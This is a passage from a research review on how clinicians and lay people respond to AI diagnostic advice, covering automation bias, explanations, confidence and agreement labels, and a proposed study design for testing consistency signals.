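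Six cases are too few to calculate an AUROC for each physician. The alternative is a regression on single decisions with crossed random effects, which are separate allowances for physicians and cases, each treated as a sample from a larger population:

log odds of a right answer = display + advice type + (display × advice type) + physician + case

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a model of this kind for a study of uncertainty displays. It allows some participants to be better than others and some questions to be harder (random intercepts), but assumes that everyone responds to the display and to the AI's correctness in the same way. If that assumption is wrong, the confidence intervals can be too narrow. A safer model lets the effect of the display vary from case to case and the effect of wrong advice vary from physician to physician (random slopes), though small studies may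 not have enough data to fit it. The laryngeal study used random intercepts in its main model and added a slope for each reader as a check.

Detecting an effect on false reassurance requires the largest sample. Each of the 72 physicians sees one such case, so there are only 24 decisions per display, and the difference between two displays has a margin of error of about 28 points. If physicians follow about half of this advice, the study would need about 175 physicians per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point change, or about 105 if each saw two such cases. These estimates do not include variation between cases, which researchers can estimate in a pilot. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* shows how to turn pilot estimates into a sample size.

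### A specification

A study with 72 physicians could detect only a large effect. A more useful version would look roughly like this:

1. Recruit at least 315 physicians who would use the software in practice, train them, check their comprehension and then randomise them equally to no signal, the real signal or a shuffled signal. All three groups see the same AI advice.
2. Run the final version of the software ten times on several hundred unpublished cases. Select 48 short ones: 16 with right advice and high agreement, 8 with right advice and low agreement, 8 with wrong advice and high agreement, and 16 with wrong advice and low agreement.
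3. Have experts who can't see the AI's answers set the reference diagnoses, using what later happened to each patient.
4. Give each physician 12 cases in random order, in the proportions 4, 2, 2 and 4. Balance the sets so that every case appears equally often with every display.
5. Record a first diagnosis with a probability, show the stored advice, and record the final diagnosis, its probability and the time taken. If the product will show advice at once, randomise some physicians in each group to that order and enlarge the sample.
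6. After the last case, ask what the labels meant, how much the physician expected them to help and how demanding the task was. Then explain the shuffling.
7. Compare the real signal with no signal to see whether it helps, and with the shuffled signal to see whether the information is the reason. Report the four types of case separately before weighting them.
8. Use a model with crossed random effects for physicians and cases, and simulate it with pilot data before fixing the sample size.
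9. Preregister the plan, and describe the shuffled signal in enough detail for others to reproduce it. *TIDieR-Placebo*, a checklist for reporting placebo controls, covers the materials and procedures to include.

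## How clinicians respond to wrong advice without a warning

A consistency signal is worth adding only if clinicians miss bad advice without one. Leaving the decision to a clinician protects patients only if the clinician reviews the software's output well, and AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review it well. Several experiments with wrong advice support that warning, but in other experiments clinicians mostly ignored advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

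### Reasonable deference and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of software that misread electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

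A doctor who reasonably defers to a usually reliable source will still be wrong sometimes. A doctor shows automation bias, by contrast, if the breathless woman's ultrasound already shows a weak heart but the doctor reads "pneumonia" on the screen and never opens the scan. Both doctors give the same wrong answer, so researchers can't tell them apart by counting errors. Researchers also need to know what evidence the doctor could have checked and how reliable the doctor had reason to think the software was.

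In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI, which was wrong on 12 of the last 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Accepting this many wrong suggestions with the image in front of them looks like automation bias, although the first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists some reason to defer. The gap in accuracy also includes the benefit of right suggestions, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones.

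### Trained physicians who could ignore the AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training and the freedom to ignore AI advice protect physicians when that advice is wrong. The study recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, and they could also use ordinary reference sources.

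The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to get recommendations without errors and the other half to get recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from marked the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 11.6 percentage points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment (10.0 to 26.6).

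These averages understate the harm from a single wrong recommendation, because the second group also got sound advice on three cases. If that group matched the first on those cases, it lost about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost closer to 40 points per misleading case.

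In many experiments, participants see the advice whether they want it or not, and may follow it because they think the researchers expect them to. That is less likely here, since the physicians chose to look at the advice. Both groups consulted ChatGPT about equally often, so the errors don't seem to have discouraged many physicians from using it.

Because of their training, the physicians probably knew that language models make mistakes. However, everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm or made physicians more comfortable relying on ChatGPT. There is little other evidence on teaching clinicians about AI. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, one found that education left clinicians' trust unchanged, and two found that knowing more about AI either made no difference to performance or made it worse.

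It is less clear whether the physicians showed automation bias or reasonable deference. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify* (2025), defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on technological suggestions, and the paper attributes the whole loss to it. But a physician who had found ChatGPT right on most earlier cases had a decent reason to follow it on the next. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the misleading cases the physicians would have solved alone, or whether half-wrong advice was worse than none.

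### Dermatologists who kept to their own answers

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025) reports almost the opposite problem. The researchers asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of about 15 years of experience, to rate 24 sets of skin lesion images on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After rating each set, the dermatologists saw a simulated AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 cases.

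When the dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a RAIR of 10%. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 86%. Overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, or 54 more right answers out of 5,352. Copying the AI every time would have added 815.

The dermatologists' high RSR may reflect a reluctance to change their answers rather than good judgment. They gave up 14% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them and corrected only 10% of their wrong ones. RAIR and RSR therefore add up to 0.96, slightly less than the 1 that random switching would give.

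Küper and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice. The difference was very small, and they measured it by the weight of advice, which also counts small movements of the slider.

The two results can both be true because of how the study scored answers. An answer was correct only if the slider was above 60 for a malignant lesion, or at 40 or below for a benign one, so every answer in between was wrong. A dermatologist who put a malignant lesion at 20 and saw the AI's slider at 80 had to move more than two-thirds of the way toward the AI to be correct. One who put it at 70 and saw the AI at 20 had to move only a fifth of the way to become wrong. The RAIR of 10% therefore makes the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were, though they did give the AI little influence, since the average weight of advice was only about 0.1.

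Rejecting all AI advice protects clinicians from the software's errors but not from their own, which can be common in complex cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians treating complex written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1% of 225 decisions made without AI.

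### How task, expertise and attitude could produce both patterns

The tasks were very different. The physicians in Pakistan had to write out possible diagnoses, evidence and next steps, and ChatGPT could supply text for all of it before they had formed a view. The dermatologists had to give an answer first, and then saw only a number. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin diagnosis in which people deferred more to the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis.

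The kind of task can't be the whole explanation, though. The radiologists in the mammogram study also judged images, and they followed wrong suggestions far more readily than the dermatologists did, perhaps because the first ten suggestions were correct. The physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* fell between these extremes. Their RAIR and RSR were both about 64%, so they rejected right advice about as often as they accepted wrong advice.

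Expertise is the most studied factor, examined in 34 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Of ten studies that compared how often the two groups followed the AI, five found that experts followed it less often and five found no clear relationship. These counts give small and large studies the same weight, and some researchers defined expertise by years of practice while others used level of training.

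We would expect mixed results if experts mainly follow less advice, whether it is right or wrong. They would lose less when the AI is wrong and gain less when it is right, so the net effect would depend on how often it is right. The dermatologists fit this pattern fairly well. The more experienced ones had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR, but accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points among those with more than five years' experience and 0.7 among the others, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

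Similarly, dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI accepted more right advice but also gave up more right answers when the advice was wrong. The effect was modest. Küper and colleagues say that trust explained 24% of the variation in RAIR, but their test statistics imply about 6%, so they seem to have reported the correlation instead of its square. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians with negative attitudes agreed with AI less often, but no study that tested whether such attitudes affected performance.

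This makes it hard to improve decisions by raising or lowering trust in general. More trust would have helped the dermatologists on most cases, but it would also have made them worse at catching wrong advice. Less trust might have protected the physicians in Pakistan from the deliberate errors, but it would also have made them worse at using correct advice.

### Whether explanations help clinicians spot errors

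In the study of acute respiratory failure described earlier, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians notice bad reasoning when the software explains its advice. HealthDay News reported that standard AI models improved clinicians' accuracy and systematically biased ones reduced it. With the biased models, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points even when clinicians saw explanations, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). *AI Consilium* notes that these explanations were visual, so the result may not apply to written reasons from a language model.

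Later studies of explanations had mixed results. Of 13 studies of performance in Jackson and colleagues' review, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations worsened it. Explanations lowered clinicians' trust in wrong advice in two studies, but in three they made wrong advice more damaging.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in one experiment. The researchers gave 257 medical students 15 cases each and asked them to spread 100 percentage points over five possible drugs, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the students in an earlier test, and the errors in it were GPT-4o's own mistakes. A random half of the students also saw an explanation. Students were paid more for accurate probabilities, which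 gave them a reason to report what they believed.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the right drug, advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Probability on the right drug, advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Implied AI accuracy, advice right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Implied AI accuracy, advice wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Implied accuracy is how accurate a student would have to believe the AI is for the change in their probabilities to follow Bayes' rule. Suppose that before seeing the advice, a student puts 60% on the right drug and 10% on the drug the AI wrongly recommends. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall equally on the other four drugs, the student should raise the recommended drug to 55%. A student who raises it to 63% is treating the AI as about 79% accurate, which was the average implied accuracy when wrong advice came with an explanation.

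The example also separates automation bias from reasonable deference. The student who follows Bayes' rule correctly still lowers the probability of the right drug from 60% to 30%, and the student who treats the AI as 79% accurate lowers it to 25%. Thirty of the 35 points lost therefore come from reasonably believing a source that is usually right, and only five come from believing it too much. The real effect of excess trust may have been larger, because GPT-4o's errors probably fell on tempting options more than on absurd ones, and a wrong recommendation of a tempting drug deserves less weight than the calculation gives it.

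Explanations raised the implied accuracy of right advice by about four percentage points and of wrong advice by about three. They made the AI more persuasive without making students noticeably better at telling when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations made students worse at this, because explanations increased the change in students' beliefs more after wrong advice than after right advice. That evidence is weak because wrong advice is more likely to contradict a student's first answer, which leaves more room for change. Students also changed their beliefs more after wrong advice even without an explanation.

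Students who started with the right answer were harmed most. When the AI gave them wrong advice, the average probability they finally gave the right drug was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Across all cases, explanations raised the probability given to the right drug by 3.3 points, because most advice was right. If these effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. A hospital that judged explanations by average accuracy would probably adopt them and not notice the harm to people who had started with the right answer.

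The format of the explanation may matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

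| GPT-4 output | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Radiologists followed wrong advice much less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, which fits Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors. But radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with a bare diagnosis as with step-by-step reasoning. These rates come from very few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with a bare diagnosis.

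Some of the 12.2-point gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the bare diagnosis in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant effect on the cases where GPT-4's output was right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison excludes cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer, so it may miss a real benefit. Overall, the experiment gives some reason to prefer step-by-step reasoning to a list, but little evidence that it helps clinicians notice wrong advice.

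Clinical knowledge may protect people from bad explanations, but it may not make good explanations useful. In the study Zewe describes, members of the public trusted both right and wrong explanations from a language model. Wrong advice did not mislead primary care clinicians, who did best when they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give to advice, but have not necessarily helped them tell right advice from wrong.

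These experiments show that wrong advice does harm, but not which information would have prevented it. For the student who put 60% on the right drug, knowing that the AI is right 73% of the time isn't enough, because using that figure correctly still lowers the 60% to 30%. If the student knew that the AI was right only 40% of the time on cases like this one, Bayes' rule would leave 51% on the right drug. A consistency signal could in principle supply the accuracy figure for such cases, and Qazi and colleagues later tried a traffic light for the same purpose, but the student would still have to understand the figure and weight it correctly.

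## How people respond when confidence or agreement is shown

An accuracy figure for the case at hand helps only if the clinician reads it correctly (the second premise) and then changes the right decisions (the third). Qazi and colleagues tested the third premise with physicians. Three other large experiments gave lay people puzzles or questions instead of patient cases, so their results are a better guide to how people treat labels in general than to how doctors would treat them.

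### A rating and a traffic light for physicians

All 72 physicians in the trial had taken a course on using language models. Each worked through six vignettes in random order during a supervised session of about 75 minutes. For each vignette, they could open a panel with a recommendation that ChatGPT had written beforehand, so everyone who opened it read the same text. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

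In the treated group the panel also held two cues. At the top was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. Below it, beside the recommendation, were a percentage and a red, orange or green light for that particular case. According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues had three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the mean of the three ratings set the colour:

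- red if the mean was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy
- orange if it was at or above the benchmark but below 100%
- green if it was 100%, which required all three models to give the maximum

If the benchmark accuracy were 90% (an invented figure), ratings of 95, 90 and 70 would average 85 and turn the light red, while ratings of 100, 100 and 97 would turn it orange. A red light could therefore accompany advice that the models rated very likely to be right, and a physician who took red to mean "probably wrong" would have misread it.

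In this report's terms, the light is a confidence score, not a consistency signal, because the three models rated ChatGPT's diagnosis instead of each making their own. A well-argued mistake may sway a reviewing model much as it sways a reviewing doctor. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement, since ratings of 100, 100 and 40 give the same result as three ratings of 80. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence of how people would respond to a line such as "9 of 10 runs agreed".

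The light may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was the model behind the advice. In the trial it rated errors that the researchers had inserted, which may be fairly easy for a model to detect. In ordinary use it would be rating its own mistakes, including those it makes every time.

### What the 7.6 points could consist of

The treated group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Over six vignettes, that adds up to a little less than half the full score for one vignette.

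Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, gives the marking scheme. Physicians earned 18 points for naming the most accurate diagnosis as their top choice and 9 for a reasonable one. Each plausible diagnosis on their list, each correct finding for or against it and each good next step earned at most one point. A physician who saw a red light and wrote two sound objections to ChatGPT's diagnosis could gain two points even if she still chose that diagnosis. Some of the gain in scores could therefore reflect fuller answers. The registration lists the accuracy of the top diagnosis as a separate outcome, but the abstract by Qazi and colleagues reports only the overall score.

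The abstract also gives a single difference for all six vignettes, without separate figures for right and wrong advice. Very different results would produce the same average:

| Change when advice was right | Change when advice was wrong | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | Physicians worked more carefully on every case |
| 0 | +15.2 | Physicians caught more errors and lost nothing on good advice |
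| −5.0 | +20.2 | Physicians grew more suspicious of all advice |

The second row is believable. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each misleading vignette lowered physicians' scores by roughly 28 points, so the cues would have recovered about half of that loss. But the third row fits the average equally well, and in that case the cues would do more harm than good in a hospital where the AI is usually right.

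The team planned to compare the effect across light colours. A benefit found only with red lights would suggest that the case-specific signal caused it. But with six vignettes, each colour appeared on only a few patients, so one unusual patient could determine the result.

Even a full breakdown by type of advice wouldn't separate the effects of the two cues, because every treated physician who opened the panel saw both the benchmark figure and the light. The figure may have helped by reminding physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes, as the team intended. It may also have done harm, because leading models score well on standard medical datasets, whereas half the recommendations in this trial were wrong. Anyone who took the figure at face value would have trusted the advice too much. The light's own effect was therefore more than 7.6 points if the figure did harm, but smaller, and possibly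 zero, if the figure helped.

To separate the effects of the two cues, researchers would need four groups, shown neither cue, only the benchmark, only the light, or both. With 72 physicians, each group would have 18. Judging by the trial's confidence interval, a comparison between the light alone and no cue would then have a margin of error of about 9 points, larger than the whole effect.

The cues could also have worked by discouraging physicians from using the AI at all. Physicians saw them only if they chose to open the panel. After two or three red lights, some may have left it closed and used their ordinary reference sources. That would raise scores in a trial where half the advice is wrong, without physicians using the advice any better. A record of who opened the panel, and when, would show whether this happened.

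The trial provides little evidence about whether physicians understood the light, because both registered outcomes are scores for the diagnostic answers. Neither measures what a physician took "red" to mean.

### A score that comes with its reasons

A light can tell a doctor to be careful, but not what to be careful about. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, built a score that breaks the doubt down by its sources. Their software compresses a patient's data into a few features, makes its prediction from those, and then tries to rebuild the original data. If it rebuilds the data badly, the patient is probably unlike the ones it learned from, and the prediction deserves less trust. The score is

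σ = Σ εⱼ ωⱼ

where εⱼ is the error in rebuilding item j of the patient's data, and ωⱼ is that item's share of the influence on the prediction. An item that the software can't rebuild raises the score a lot if the prediction depends on it and hardly at all if it doesn't.

In one example, the software wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The score was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the entry recording that he smoked. An oncologist who looked at this remarked that a yes or no wasn't enough, and that one would have to know how much he smoked. A doctor can ask the patient that, but a line saying how many runs agreed would not have prompted the question.

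A small pilot with medical experts compared this breakdown with the score alone. The breakdown raised the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones. However, a pilot can't establish the effect. Confidence in a prediction is also a measure of trust, so the result doesn't show whether the experts would have treated patients differently.

### Lay people follow labels that are hardly better than chance

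In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 adults from the general public 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their own answer. The researchers simulated the AI, scripting it to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles and choosing the confidence labels themselves.

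On eight puzzles, the label matched the AI's answer, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven, the label was misleading, showing high confidence for a wrong answer or low confidence for a right one. The remaining five answers carried the middle label. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) when the label matched the answer, and by 2 points (0 to 4) when it was misleading.

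Fregosi and colleagues call the first set of labels calibrated and the second miscalibrated. This is an unusual use of the word, because calibration describes a whole set of scores, and even a perfectly calibrated system can be highly confident in a wrong answer. Everyone used the same system, and the experiment compares the cases where its labels happened to match the correctness of its answers with the cases where they didn't. It doesn't compare a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one.

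The paper's two bias measures, which are the odds ratios introduced earlier, show what participants did with the labels. They convert roughly to these rates of switching to the AI's answer:

| Label | AI right, participant wrong at first | AI wrong, participant right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 65% | 32% |
| Moderately confident | 41% | 7% |
| Slightly confident | 14% | 12% |

The switching rate rose by about 51 percentage points from the lowest label to the highest when the advice was right, and by about 20 points when it was wrong. But the high and low labels were nearly useless as a guide, pointing the right way on only eight of 15 puzzles. Nobody had told participants how reliable the labels were, and participants seem to have taken them at face value.

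Participants also rated advice with fitting labels as slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the mismatch without being told. If they did, it helped them very little. The confidence level shown on the label had a larger effect on these ratings, which averaged 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

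The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful because each puzzle had the same label for everybody, and some wrong answers are tempting whatever the label. This may be why participants accepted wrong advice less often with the middle label than with the low one, which makes little sense as a response to the labels. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were many participants, but they don't account for there being only seven or eight puzzles of each kind. The experiment also had no group without labels, so it can't show whether the labels did more good than harm overall.

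In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of these puzzles unaided, so they stood to gain by following an AI that was right half the time. But a physician who is usually right is more likely to give up a correct answer by switching, and can weigh a high-confidence label against their medical knowledge.

### Panels of AIs and the effect of one dissenter

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied something closer to a consistency signal. Each of 348 crowdworkers in Japan judged from short profiles either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. For each of 50 profiles, they gave a first answer, read the advice and then gave a final answer.

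In the main experiment, 260 participants got advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple program that predicts through a series of yes-or-no splits, and was right on exactly 70% of the profiles. Participants read each AI's prediction in turn, with a short explanation worded by GPT-4o. The screen showed no agreement score, so participants had to notice for themselves how many AIs agreed.

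Three AIs produced better decisions than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

How far the AIs agreed made a much larger difference to behaviour than how many there were. With five AIs, participants whose first answer differed from the majority's switched to it at these rates:

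| Split among the five AIs | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI significantly reduced switching for reoffending and dating, but not for income. Someone who reads "9 of 10 runs agreed" might similarly react more to the one run that differed than to the nine that agreed, though runs of one model are not separate advisers with their own explanations.

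When all three AIs on a panel agreed, participants accepted right advice more often, but they also gave up right answers more often when the panel was wrong. On the income task, they abandoned 79% of right first answers when a unanimous panel contradicted them and 40% when a divided panel did. The figures for the other two tasks were 58% and 25%, and 68% and 35%. The sum of RAIR and RSR, which is 1 for someone who switches at random, was between 0.91 and 1.11 for every task, whether or not the AIs agreed. At a given level of agreement, then, participants could barely tell a right majority from a wrong one.

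Tsuchiya and Baba call this over-reliance, and it is by the usual outcome-based definition. But they acknowledge that participants who followed unanimous panels gained more than they lost, because the panels were more accurate than the participants.

Whether participants reacted too strongly to a single dissenting AI depends on how independent the AIs were. If five AIs that are each right 70% of the time made their mistakes independently, a unanimous majority would be right 99% of the time, a majority of four 93%, and a majority of three 70%. People who reasoned this way would respond almost identically to the first two, but participants responded differently. However, the AIs had all learned from the same 500 examples and probably shared many errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than those figures imply. The level of agreement also depended on the profile and was not randomly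 assigned, so profiles that split the AIs may have differed in other ways that made people keep their first answer.

The paper interprets the results partly as conformity, which psychologists divide into two kinds. People show informational conformity when they follow others because they think the others are probably right, and normative conformity when they do so to avoid standing out. There is good reason to think informational conformity occurred here, and some participants wrote that they had treated the majority's answer as more likely to be right.

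There is little evidence that participants switched because of social pressure. Their average ratings of the pressure they felt from the AIs were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. These ratings correlated significantly with switching in only one of nine groups, and there would be a 37% chance of at least one such result if no relationship existed. In a second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone. This should have increased switching if people were giving in to a group, but the differences were small and not significant.

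### Uncertainty for an answer, a step or a word

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* is the closest to medicine of the lay studies. In it, 192 people in the United States answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. All had a university degree and none worked in medicine. The model's answers were fixed in advance, four right and four wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer.

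The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first showed no uncertainty information. The second used a bar to show the model's self-stated uncertainty about the whole answer. The third diagrammed the answer, linking a main claim to points for and against it, with a self-stated uncertainty for each. The fourth shaded each word according to its token probability, with darker red for words the model was less likely to choose.

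| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words, which was meant to reveal weak points in the answer, raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% overall, and by about the same amount for right answers as for wrong ones. A few red words on a mostly pale background may have made the answer look as though it had been checked, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

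People who saw the step-by-step diagram, by contrast, ran a web search on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. They also followed links less often (32% compared with 56%). The size of this drop is uncertain because another part of the paper gives much lower figures for the same group: 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong.

Searching less seems to have done little harm here, though it could be dangerous for a doctor. People with the diagram searched on 16% of questions when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong, so the searches they skipped were mostly ones that would have confirmed a right answer. They accepted wrong answers as often as people without the diagram did. They may have used the diagram to decide when checking was worthwhile, although their searches on wrong answers didn't raise their accuracy.

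Weak uncertainty scores could explain why no display improved decisions. The researchers adjusted the diagram's scores with an existing calibration method, but they did not select answers for the quality of their scores, and such scores often indicate high confidence in wrong answers. If the scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, even a reader who used them perfectly would have gained little, and the first premise would have failed rather than the second or third. A study could distinguish these failures by measuring the AUROC of its own scores on its own questions.

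Participants also rated their confidence in the AI's answers about the same with all four displays, at 3.4 to 3.6 out of 5. Their confidence in themselves, however, fell from 4.25 with no uncertainty information to 4.09 with the single bar and 3.96 with the diagram. A doctor who became less sure of a right diagnosis would be more likely to accept a wrong answer from the AI, while one who became less sure of a wrong diagnosis might order the scan.

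### What people take a label to mean

None of the measures listed for the four larger experiments asks people how many of 100 answers with a given label they expect to be right. The second premise is therefore mostly inferred from people's behaviour.

Fregosi and colleagues note that some researchers have treated 75% confidence as high and others have treated it as medium, so people may interpret the same number differently. They therefore used words instead of percentages, but words leave people to guess the number. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well, even though it carried the same information about the answer.

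A line such as "9 of 10 runs agreed" is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on the model and the kind of case. A physician can learn that meaning only from the model's designers or from long experience with feedback.

### Informing, slowing down or persuading

A signal could change clinicians' decisions in three ways. It could inform them, so that they give good advice more weight and bad advice less. It could prompt them to stop and think, whatever it showed. Or it could persuade them, so that they find advice with a high score more convincing than the score's track record justifies. More than one of these may happen at once. For example, a physician might stop to think after seeing a red light but be persuaded by a green one.

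Right final answers alone won't distinguish between them. Nor will it help much to look only at wrong advice with a high score. A well-informed clinician will follow such advice more often than one who sees no score, because a high score usually means that the advice is right. Other observations are more useful:

| | The signal informs | The signal prompts reflection | The signal persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
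| Real labels replaced by shuffled ones | The benefit disappears | The benefit remains | High labels still attract people |
| Clinicians learn that the labels are less accurate than they thought | They give the labels less weight | Little changes | Little changes |
| Checking after a high label, compared with no label | Less | More | Less |
| Checking after a low label, compared with no label | More | More | Little change |

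The second row is probably the best test of whether the label informs physicians or persuades them. In the invented examples earlier, answers with high agreement were right 88% of the time on ordinary questions and 64% of the time on harder ones. Researchers could show two groups of physicians the same label, "9 of 10 runs agreed", on cases from both sets where it is true, and tell only one group which set each case came from. Physicians in that group should follow the label less on the harder cases if they are using it as information. If they follow it just as often, the label is persuading them.

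Of these predictions, the experiments with lay people tend to support persuasion. Participants in the puzzle study followed labels that were hardly better than chance, and shading the words of an answer increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. The results from the panels of AIs fit information at least as well as persuasion, because unanimity was a sign of accuracy and people responded to it. People who saw the step-by-step diagram searched less, which is hard to reconcile with reflection if reflection means checking more.

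It is still unclear how these signals affect physicians. Three explanations fit the result of Qazi and colleagues' trial. Red lights could have helped physicians identify which recommendations to doubt. The light and the benchmark figure together could have made them more careful on all six vignettes. Green or orange lights could have led them to accept good recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, which would raise their scores even if they caught no errors.

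Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes made better decisions when an AI was made to seem more confident than it was. The dermatologists who corrected only 10% of their wrong answers might well have gained from such a display, but it would have hurt the physicians in Pakistan whom wrong advice misled. A designer who exaggerated the AI's confidence would need to know which kind of user they were dealing with, and would be misleading that user on purpose.

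## Workload and the cost of checking

A doctor who sees "6 of 10 runs agreed" and takes it seriously has to follow up, for example by rereading the notes or ordering the ultrasound. The fourth premise is that doctors can take on this extra work. This is hard to test, partly because researchers use "workload" to mean several different things.

### Four kinds of workload

Felt effort is how demanding a doctor finds the work, and time per case is how long each patient, image or record takes. Volume is the number of cases or alerts people must handle. Spare attention is what the doctor has left for anything else, such as noticing that the patient in the next bed looks worse.

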